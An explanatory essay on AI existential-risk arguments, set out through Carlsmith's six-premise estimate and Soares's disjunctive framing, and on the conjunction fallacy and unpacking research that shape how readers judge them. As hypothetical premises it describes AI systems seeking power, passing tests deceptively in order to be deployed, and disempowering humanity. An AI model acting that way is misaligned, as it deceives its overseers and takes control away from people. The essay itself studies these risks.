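# Why multi-step AI catastrophe arguments persuade or repel careful skeptics

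## The shape of the argument and the arithmetic behind it

A multi-step argument reaches its conclusion through several claims, each depending on the ones before it. Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, have this structure. The steps are that AI systems of a certain power will exist, that people will use them, that the systems will not reliably do what their makers want, and so on until humans are no longer in control. Every step is uncertain, and people who have followed the same steps assign very different probabilities to the conclusion.

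The informal name for that probability is P(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses by AI experts that range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). These guesses are loose, and the experts may not all have had the same event or date in mind, but differences of wording can hardly explain such a wide range.

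Long chains of reasoning are normal on both sides of the debate. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract guests' reasoning about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast. A typical conclusion rested on four to seven premises, with a median of five. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 on average against 5.47). For 76% of conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unspoken. Listeners often have to supply a missing step before they can judge the argument, so it is useful to have a version with every step written down.

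### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) set out six premises and assigned a probability to each. Carlsmith worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, and moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025. The argument concerns a disaster in which flawed objectives lead AI systems to seek power over people, and nobody manages to stop the systems.

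Carlsmith calls the systems in question APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. Their picture of the world is accurate enough to include what they would gain by having power over humans.

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the premises short labels in his critique of the argument, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). All six premises concern the period up to 2070.

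| Premise | In plain words | Carlsmith's 2021 probability, assuming every row above is true |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% |
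| Power-Seeking | Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage between them. | 65% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

"Alignment" in the third row is the field's word for getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

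Carlsmith's 20% doubt about Incentives comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialized programs might do the valuable work without anything that plans as a whole. On Alignment Difficulty, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many faulty systems before anyone relies on them, and expects liability and public backlash to make companies wary. But a system might behave well in testing to get deployed, and a company under competitive pressure might go ahead knowing the danger. Carlsmith puts Disempowerment at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the loss of everything.

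The Catastrophe premise is nearly a tautology under the definition at the start of this section. But Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilization could realistically reach. Someone who expects AI systems to build a wonderful world without human direction could therefore accept the other five premises and reject this one.

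### Why the numbers multiply

A claim that several things are all true is a conjunction. It can never be more probable than any one of its parts, because every situation in which all of them hold is also a situation in which that one holds. This is the conjunction rule. It gives a ceiling, and to get an actual figure one needs conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. The chain rule then says, for three claims:

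P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose the chance of rain on Saturday is 30%. If it rains, there is a 50% chance that the organizers of an outdoor concert will cancel. If it rains and they cancel, there is an 80% chance that they will refund the tickets. The chance of all three is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 12%.

The chain rule requires each probability to assume that the earlier steps have happened, which is what "given" means here. The steps do not have to be independent. If the organizers almost never cancel in dry weather, the overall chance of a cancellation is only about 16%. Using that 16% for the middle step instead of 50% would give roughly 4%, a third of the right answer, because it would count the unlikelihood of rain twice.

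Carlsmith's six probabilities are multiplied in the same way. Possibility and Incentives together give 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, so in 2021 Carlsmith thought it slightly more likely than not that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and that people would have strong reasons to build them. Multiplying by 0.40 for Alignment Difficulty lowers the figure to 20.8%. Power-Seeking (0.65) lowers it to 13.5%, Disempowerment (0.40) to 5.4%, and Catastrophe (0.95) to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%.

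Four of the six premises got better than even odds, and none got less than 40%, yet their product is about one in twenty. Such products are also very sensitive to modest differences of opinion. A reader who gives every premise 90% gets 53% for the conclusion, while one who gives every premise 30% gets 0.07%. They differ by a factor of three on each premise and by a factor of 729 on the conclusion. A difference of a little more than a factor of two on each premise would produce a hundredfold gap.

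It is easy to lose track of the conditions. Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment assumes a world where misaligned systems are already in use and have done a trillion dollars of damage. Without those assumptions, almost anyone would give a lower number. Thorstad restates the six premises without their conditions, which is a good way to ask whether each is true, but the probabilities of these unconditional versions cannot simply be multiplied together.

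The conditional form also lets a reader replace one number without changing the later ones. Someone who now considers Possibility nearly certain can set it to 100%, and multiplying Carlsmith's other five figures then gives about 8%. Readers can also replace all six, as superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts) later did.

### What the 5% leaves out

Carlsmith notes in the 2021 report that the 5% estimate is a lower bound. The product is the probability that all six premises hold, but a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one fails. Scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. A dangerous system that nobody found attractive to use might get loose by accident. Or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for cases like these.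 The estimate also excludes catastrophes in which misaligned power-seeking isn't central, such as those caused by people deliberately using AI to do terrible harm, so it is narrower than a P(doom).

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to above 10%. The note has no new figures for the separate premises, so people still use the ones from 2021.

By Carlsmith's own account, the original numbers deserve little weight. Multiplying low-end guesses for the premises gave about 0.1%, while high-end guesses gave about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind. Carlsmith also mentions the charge that multiplying many steps is misleading, and as a partial check reran the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The answer was again about 5%. Carlsmith picked both sets of numbers and knew the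 first result when picking the second, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring, and Carlsmith does not claim more for it.

### The same argument turned around

A disjunction claims that at least one of several things is true, so it is at least as probable as the most probable of them. Say a household will lose its internet connection this year if its router breaks (10% likely) or its provider has an outage (20% likely). The chance of losing the connection is at least 20% and at most 30%, the sum of the two. If the two faults are independent, it is 28%, because the chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Adding another claim can raise the probability of a disjunction but never lower it, and the reverse is true of a conjunction.

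If a catastrophe along Carlsmith's lines needs all the premises to be true, humanity avoids it if any one of them is false. In an appendix, Carlsmith works this out for the three-premise version. There is a 35% chance that APS systems never become feasible. If they do (65%), there is a 65% chance that aligned systems are no harder to build than misaligned ones, which adds 42.25 percentage points. If they are harder to build, there is still an 80% chance that the misaligned systems never disempower people on a catastrophic scale, which adds another 18.2. The total is 95.45%. Multiplying the three premises' probabilities gives the remaining 4.55%, so both calculations express the same beliefs.

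Others start by listing what has to go right for humanity to survive. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, does this in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (posted as So8res, 2022). ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) The state of the world has to allow someone to use AI to make things good. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment well enough, and in time. The organization that gets there first has to be able to tell a real solution from a fake one and keep its technology from leaking. Each of these breaks down into further conditions. On this picture, catastrophe is disjunctive because failing any one of the conditions for survival is enough to cause it. Soares puts the probability of catastrophe within our lifetimes above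 90%.

A list like that can lead to a high probability of catastrophe, as some made-up numbers show. If each of the three broad conditions had a 50% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of survival would be 12.5% and the chance of catastrophe 87.5%. Soares does not multiply probabilities, and concedes that the conditions are correlated, since a world competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others, and that success on one front can sometimes make up for failure on another. Survival is therefore more likely than it would seem from multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities as if they were independent.

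*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry, uses Carlsmith and Soares as its two examples and adds that both models simplify. A real disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C alone is true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) contains the same mixture. It traces a longer sequence, from a hazardous AI process through its spread and failed attempts to intervene to the failure of recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway, and that blocking one pathway leaves the others open. For example, showing that AI could cause severe disruption does not show that humanity could never recover.

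Both formats are logically valid, so the choice between them has to rest on claims about the world, mainly whether a single failure would be enough to cause catastrophe. A commenter under Soares's post, titotal, objected that the list treats the victory of an early rogue AI as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. Carlsmith more or less states it, under Disempowerment, and gives it 40%. A good part of the gap between 5% and 90% comes from differences like this, where one person states a premise that the other assumes.

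### Who counts as a careful skeptic

A careful skeptic is someone who has studied the argument for AI catastrophe, engages with its steps and still gives the conclusion a low probability. There is no agreed cutoff for "low", but Carlsmith treated 5% as serious cause for concern, so the label better fits people whose estimates are well below that. It does not fit people who dismiss the argument as science fiction without saying which step fails.

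Many AI experts have not examined the argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. The Power-Seeking premise relies heavily on it. Respondents who were less familiar with the idea tended to agree more that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated.

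Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. That is probably right for some respondents, but the correlation between familiarity and skepticism was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. The influence may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship program. The survey is good evidence that uninformed skeptics exist, but it does not show that informed skeptics are rare.

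Thorstad, an informed skeptic, lists several places where a person might resist Carlsmith's argument. One could doubt that such powerful systems are feasible by 2070, ask which kinds of disempowerment are likely, or deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. Thorstad's own objection is to instrumental convergence, which both Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking depend on. Power may well be useful for almost any goal, but it does not follow that an agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people and the rule of law matter too.

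Thorstad also thinks the argument must show that AI systems will be severely misaligned. Some degree of misalignment is easy to show, but it can be harmless, as in a system that slightly overvalues drinking green tea. Thorstad thinks the usual examples, in which simple programs exploit badly written goals, do not establish severe misalignment.

Some of the support for this is weak. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, whether it would give every living person tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is little evidence of how a far more capable system would act if it could gain real power. Even so, there is a logical gap between "power would be useful" and "the system will take over", and a defender of the argument has to fill it. Thorstad is one of the three editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, the Oxford University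 Press volume for which Carlsmith prepared a shorter version of the report, so their disagreement isn't due to Thorstad not having read Carlsmith.

### One list, two reactions

Some readers find none of the six premises absurd and conclude that the case is strong. Others notice that all six have to be true and treat the length of the list as a reason for doubt. Readers can reach either conclusion without making a mistake in arithmetic.

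Carlsmith was both persuaded by the argument and skeptical of it. He calls the risk "disturbingly substantive", but a few pages earlier he concedes that the whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go" and that visions of the future of this type generally turn out wrong. Soares met similar skepticism from other people. He had meant that humanity would have to thread a needle to survive, but people kept remarking that it would apparently have to walk a tightrope and thread a needle to arrive at catastrophe, and asking how anyone could be so confident that it would.

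## Why a detailed story can seem more likely than it is

Under the conjunction rule, adding detail to a story can never make it more probable. Yet people often judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that already covers it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems. Psychologists still disagree about how to explain the results.

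### The Linda problem

The best-known problem describes a fictitious woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined antinuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement."

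Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable than the shorter one. Yet 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics ranked it as more probable, as did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability.

Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the mistake obvious. They showed 142 undergraduates only the two statements, and 85% still chose the feminist bank teller. They changed the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% still rated the longer one higher. When students had to choose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize, 56% chose the longer one. Graduate students with several statistics courses did better on a simple version of the problem, but 36% still got it wrong.

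Knowing the subject did not help much either. Practicing physicians ranked how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms. Shortness of breath is typical of the condition, and partial paralysis is very unusual. The physicians tended to rank the two together as more probable than partial paralysis alone, and they broke the conjunction rule 91% of the time across five problems of this type.

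### Adding a cause to a forecast

A catastrophe story is mostly about causes and effects, and the same paper includes experiments on how people judge those. In one, participants considered a Mr. F., chosen at random from a health survey of adult men. Fifty-eight percent judged it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. A second version removed the causal link by making the man over 55 an unrelated Mr. G. Each fact was as probable as before, but the error rate fell to 29%.

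Adding a motive has a similar effect. Participants read about a Mr. P., a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked what the police might conclude. In one group, 23% ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee above the possibility that he was a drug addict. For another group, the first possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. Naming a motive should have lowered the probability, because he could have killed an employee for many other reasons.

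The forecasting experiments are the closest to AI risk. In April 1982, 245 undergraduates estimated the chances of several events in 1983. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul did the same. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw either the outcome alone or the outcome with a possible cause, but not both.

| Who estimated | Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause | Estimate |
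|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

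(The estimates are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

The professionals rated the Polish scenario more than three times as likely as the diplomatic break it contained. The effect was smaller for the oil scenario. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning them adds little. In the crime problems, too, adding a motive raised the estimate most when the motive was plausible but not obvious.

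### Gambles and marbles

The same error can occur in a choice between gambles, with no story involved. Suppose one gamble pays if a single event with a 50% chance occurs, and another pays only if four independent events, each with an 80% chance, all occur. The second looks attractive because each event is likely, but it wins only 41% of the time. A third gamble, which pays if at least one of four independent events occurs, each with a 20% chance, looks poor because each event is unlikely, but it wins 59% of the time.

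In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of events. Their choices showed that they overestimated the probability that every event in a series would happen (a conjunction) and underestimated the probability that at least one would (a disjunction), as if their estimates had shifted toward the probabilities of the individual events.

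The tendency does not depend much on how the question is asked. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied whether the events were repeatable or unique, whether they were causally linked, and whether people answered in percentages or chances. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, but every strategy led them to overestimate the probability of the conjunction.

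People can overestimate the chance that several steps will all happen even after gaining experience with each one. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students watch 40 marbles come out of each of five boxes. The students then estimated the chance of drawing a given kind of marble from one box, and of drawing given kinds from two boxes at once. Repeating the whole procedure made them better at telling the more probable combinations from the less probable ones, but they still overestimated the combinations by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 18 the first time. They broke the conjunction rule about half the time in both rounds.

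A memory aid helped more. In a second experiment, some students could see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the combinations. They overestimated by an average of 8 points, compared with 20 for students who relied on memory. By the last round, 8 of the 20 students with the aid made the error on fewer than a tenth of the questions, but 6 still made it on more than nine-tenths.

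### Why people make the error

Tversky and Kahneman explain the Linda problem mainly by representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture. Linda doesn't resemble a stereotypical bank teller, and making the teller a feminist improves the match. A separate group of students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each category, and their ranking was almost the same as the ranking by probability (a correlation of 0.98). When the researchers left out the character sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

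However, people also make this error when they have no stereotype to go on. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, describe experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen in which people judged the eyes and hair color of aliens on imaginary planets. They made the error as often as in Linda-type problems with matching probabilities. They also made it as often when the two statements were about different people, such as Linda being a feminist and someone called Bill playing jazz. Representativeness may explain why people think Linda is so likely to be a feminist, but it cannot fully explain why they combine the two probabilities badly.

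Tversky and Kahneman propose that causal stories seem too likely because of anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to a number that comes easily to mind. People find it easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded Poland than how likely it is that both will happen. The first probability is much higher, so their estimate of the second ends up too high. In a percentage version of the heart attack problem, people who made the error estimated that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A different group estimated that 59% of the men over 55 had had one. So the first group had not simply answered the easier question, but that question may have influenced their estimate.

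#### Averaging instead of multiplying

A third possibility is that people average the steps. Nilsson and colleagues tested a version in which the less likely step gets most of the weight:

judged probability of both = 0.8 × (the lower probability) + 0.2 × (the higher probability)

Suppose a reader gives the first step of a story a 30% chance and thinks the second step is 90% likely if the first one happens. The chance of both is 0.30 × 0.90, or 27%, so adding the second step should lower the reader's estimate from 30%. Under the formula, the estimate instead rises to 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90%, or 42%.

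An unlikely step, by contrast, lowers the reader's estimate, but by far too little. If the second step had only a 10% chance, the reader's estimate would fall from 30% to 14% under the formula, while the right answer would be 3%.

In the marble experiments, this formula predicted most people's estimates better than multiplication did, including those of 18 of the 21 students who worked from memory. But an average always lies between the two numbers, so people who averaged would make the conjunction error whenever the numbers differed. Costello and Watts point out that even allowing for random slips, they would make it at least half the time. In an experiment by Fisk and Pidgeon that Costello and Watts reanalyze, however, the error rate ranged from under 10% for some pairs of events to over 80% for others.

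Averaging is also hard to reconcile with two of the 1983 results. Fewer people made the error in the Mr. F. problem when the causal link was removed, although the two probabilities being averaged were the same. And in a problem about a runner, 48% of students ranked the combination of a fast second half and a four-minute mile as more likely than either one alone, but an average can't be higher than both of the numbers being averaged.

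#### Correct reasoning with random errors

Costello and Watts argue that people follow probability theory, but with noisy memories. In their model, a person estimates how common an event is by recalling a sample of cases and counting the ones that fit, occasionally misclassifying one. If the event is rare, many more cases don't fit than do, so most of the mistakes add to the count and the estimate comes out too high. Conjunctions are harder to classify, so Costello and Watts assume that people make more mistakes with them.

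Suppose an event has a true probability of 5%, and the event together with its likely cause has a probability of 4%. Costello and Watts fitted error rates of 5% for single events and 9% for conjunctions to one set of experiments. With those rates, the average estimates would be 9.5% for the event alone and about 12.3% for the event with its cause. The conjunction would seem more likely, although nobody used a wrong rule. In a simulation of the Fisk and Pidgeon experiment, the model's rates of this reversal differed from the real ones by about 4 percentage points on average, though it fell short of the highest observed rates.

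The marble experiments are harder to explain by noise. If noise caused the errors, students who answered inconsistently should have made more of them, but Nilsson and colleagues found no such relationship. With only 29 students, that is not a strong test. The size of the overestimate is a bigger problem. In the noise model, the average overestimate can't exceed the error rate, so a 17-point overestimate requires an error rate of at least 17%, about twice the figure above.

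People probably use more than one method to judge how likely a story is. Whichever explanation is right, several studies have found that the error is most common when one part is unlikely, the other is likely, and the unlikely part becomes much more probable if the likely part is true. Many disaster stories have this form, with an improbable ending and a believable cause that would make it much less surprising.

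### Did people misread the question?

Some critics think many participants gave sensible answers to a different question. Lu (2015) reviews the dispute in *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*. A person who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" might take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case it is reasonable to judge the second more likely. The word "and" may also cause confusion, because in everyday speech it does not always mean that both things are true.

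Lu found some evidence for this by using diagrams to check how participants understood the longer statement. Some had read it as "or", or as though it denied one of its parts. But misreading doesn't explain most of the results. Lu cites a study in which violations were still common even though "bank teller and not a feminist" was listed as a separate option. Of the 62 physicians Tversky and Kahneman asked, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one of several the patient might have.

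Another of the 1983 experiments offered students a bet without using the word "probability". They chose a sequence of colors and won $25 if it came up in repeated rolls of a die with four green and two red faces. One sequence was the same as another with an extra green at the start, so it could come up only if the shorter one did too. Among students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because its mix of colors was closer to the die's.

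Wording still makes a large difference. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages in the heart attack problem, 65% of students made the error. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did, and 11% did when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Counting people may make the question clearer, or may make it easier to see that one group is part of the other.

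The dispute matters most for the Linda problem and least for the forecasts, because the forecasters saw only one version of each question and so had no shorter statement beside the longer one to reinterpret. Some of them may still have read "an invasion and a break in relations" as a question about what would follow an invasion. Readers of a scenario about the future could easily do the same.

### When experts imagine many scenarios

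The political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts for almost 20 years and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. One chapter tests the scenario exercises that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes the exercise on whether Canada would break up. The experts considered many combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility, and gave each a probability, instead of answering a single question about Quebec leaving.

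The combinations were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. The experts' answers to the simple question did, but after the exercise the total averaged 158%. It was 209% for the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily. The exercise had less effect on those he calls hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything.

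A total of 158% means that some of the probabilities were too high, but it doesn't show which ones. According to a summary of the book on Econlib (2006), an economics website, the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and foxes who specialized in the topic were the most affected. Collins reports that even scaling the numbers back to 100% left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs, although foxes were normally better forecasters.

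Experts have the same difficulty when they think about the past. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics think about ways history could have gone differently. The more effort they put into exploring the alternatives, the more they risked assigning too much probability to too many of them. So an expert may overrate a scenario because they have worked through its details. Refusing to consider scenarios is hardly a solution, since "hedgehogs", experts who rely on one big theory, usually forecast poorly.

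### Reading a catastrophe story

Suppose one person estimates the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, and another estimates the chance that this happens because companies under competitive pressure release misaligned AI systems that then take power. The forecasting experiments suggest that the second person will often give the higher number. The difference should be largest for people who had never thought of that cause, and small for those who already know the argument well.

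If the same reader rates the story as more likely than its outcome, at least one estimate is wrong, but the conjunction rule doesn't show which. The students who put a deadly flood at 2.2% may have forgotten about earthquakes and so estimated too low a chance. Similarly, a reader who had never considered how AI might cause a catastrophe can reasonably raise their estimate after reading about one way it could happen. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. After reading a story, it helps to estimate the chance of the outcome by any route, and then how much of that chance comes from the route in the story.

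The probabilities Carlsmith gives his six premises multiply to about 5%, but their average is 64%. Without the last premise, which Carlsmith puts at 95%, the product is 5.4% and the average is 58%, so adding it lowers the product slightly but raises the average by 6 points. Few readers who see the numbers written down would average them. But a reader who has only the story, and finds each step fairly believable, has no numbers to multiply and could easily come away with an impression closer to the average.

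The same error makes any outcome with a believable step-by-step story seem more likely than it is, including a good outcome. Someone who imagines each step of a plan for safe AI development succeeding may, like the people choosing between Bar-Hillel's gambles, give too little weight to the many separate ways the plan could fail.

It is less clear how strong the effect is for a real argument about AI. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error and warned that the results do not show how common it is elsewhere. Most of the experiments combined only two events, while Carlsmith's argument has six premises, some of which many readers find doubtful. A doubtful step can lower the estimate even for someone who averages the steps' probabilities, and in some experiments adding steps made people believe the conclusion less.

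## Why spelling out the steps can make the outcome seem less likely

In the forecasting experiments, adding a believable cause to an outcome made the outcome seem more likely. But people can also lose confidence in a connection when they learn how it works. *Interpolating causal mechanisms* (Stephan, Tentori and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in seven experiments and calls it "the paradox of knowing more". Other studies have found that listing several ways an event could come about can make it seem either more or less likely.

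### A newly discovered step

Stephan and colleagues gave all their participants the same data on how a cause and an effect went together. They then told some participants that follow-up research showed the cause produced the effect directly, and told others that it showed the cause worked through an intermediate variable. Since the data had not changed, both groups should have given the same probability that the effect would follow the cause. In every experiment, people who had learned about the intermediate step gave a lower probability.

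An example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose 80% of patients who take a drug recover, and researchers discover that the drug works by raising the level of an enzyme. The drug always worked that way, so the recovery rate is still 80%. If patients recover only when the enzyme rises, the probability that the drug raises the enzyme, multiplied by the probability that a patient then recovers, must equal 80%. It does if each probability is about 89%. Someone who uses the original 80% for the first step alone, and then multiplies it by another 80% for the second, gets 64%.

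Stephan and colleagues attribute their results to this kind of confusion. When people learn of a step that was always part of a process, they often react as if it had just been added. Actually adding a step would be a good reason to lower the estimate. If the hospital began requiring a second doctor's approval for the drug, for example, fewer patients would get it.

The drop was clearly an error because the participants had data that determined the overall relationship. Nobody has such data for AI catastrophe. Suppose a reader guesses that powerful AI systems, once built, would have a 10% chance of permanently disempowering humanity. The reader then learns that companies would first have to put the systems to use, and that the systems would have to seek power and overcome resistance. If the reader had already allowed for whatever would have to happen along the way, the list is no reason to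 lower the 10%. But if the reader had imagined the systems taking over as soon as someone switched them on, the reader had overlooked these requirements and can reasonably lower the number.

The mistake is easier to recognize in a link that people know from experience. If someone thinks competition often pushes companies to release products too early, hearing that the companies do so by cutting testing short shouldn't make them less confident.

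Learning about a mechanism can strengthen belief in a cause. In experiments reported in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, people who read about a full mechanism gave higher causal ratings than people who read about none. The mechanism's effect on how good an explanation they thought they had was more than twice as large as its effect on causal ratings. But participants were rating a causal claim, not estimating how often the effect follows the cause. A reader could find a detailed account more illuminating and still give its outcome a lower probability.

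People can also accept each link in a causal chain but doubt that the first event causes the last. In one sequence from Johnson and Ahn (2015), Ned eats very spicy food, then drinks a lot of water, then needs to urinate. Participants agreed that the food caused the drinking and that the drinking caused the need to urinate, but they gave much lower ratings to the claim that the food caused the need to urinate.

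### Listing the ways an event could happen

Detail can also take the form of alternatives, any one of which would be enough. Psychologists call it unpacking when someone replaces a general description of an event with a list of particular ways it could happen. The best-known account of how this affects people comes from Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is

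s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s stands for support, the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind.

Suppose a traveler sees 2 units of support for "my trip will be delayed" and 8 for "my trip will be on time", and so judges the probability of a delay to be 2/10, or 20%. A friend then mentions fog, a strike and engine trouble. The traveler had forgotten about the strike, and the other two now seem more vivid, so support for a delay rises to 4. The traveler's estimate rises to 4/12, or 33%, although the trip is no riskier than before. If the friend had instead listed reasons to expect an on-time arrival, the traveler's estimate of the probability of a delay would have fallen.

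In one demonstration, people estimated a 58% probability that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Other people judged cancer, heart attack and "other natural causes" separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

Expertise does not remove the effect. In Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read the same description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two more conditions. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the longer list gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the longer one.

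The same researchers asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in the hospital, dying after discharge but within a year, living for one to ten years, or living longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so in this case being specific made the estimates less accurate.

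The problem disappeared when there were only two possibilities. One group of medical students gave the man a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and another gave him a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that people overestimate whatever a question specifies and neglect what it leaves vague. They advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail.

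A longer list of reasons can be less convincing. In *Making probability judgments of future product failures*, Biswas, Keller and Burman (2012) found that consumers thought a product more likely to fail after imagining reasons why it might. But as they imagined more reasons, their estimates rose and then fell.

### Strange examples

In 1999 Constantinos Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that naming examples of an event can lower the probability people give it. Students gave a lower probability to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to "death from a natural cause". Both phrases cover the same deaths, but few people think of asthma or flu as a typical way to die. This result contradicts support theory, which says naming examples should never lower a probability because each one adds some support or none.

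A follow-up, *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001), tested 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One scenario describes Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely she was to hate "some types of pets". Others saw the same question with an example added, either "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Sarah might well hate tarantulas but probably doesn't hate horses.

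| Version of the question | Average estimate across scenarios |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2% |
| Typical example in the question (tarantulas) | 57.3% |
| Atypical example in the question (horses) | 44.6% |
| Atypical example only in a list studied beforehand | 55.0% |

The typical example made almost no difference, while the atypical one lowered the average by more than 11 points. The atypical example had this effect only when it was part of what students were judging. Students who had just memorized a list of words including "horses" gave the usual answers.

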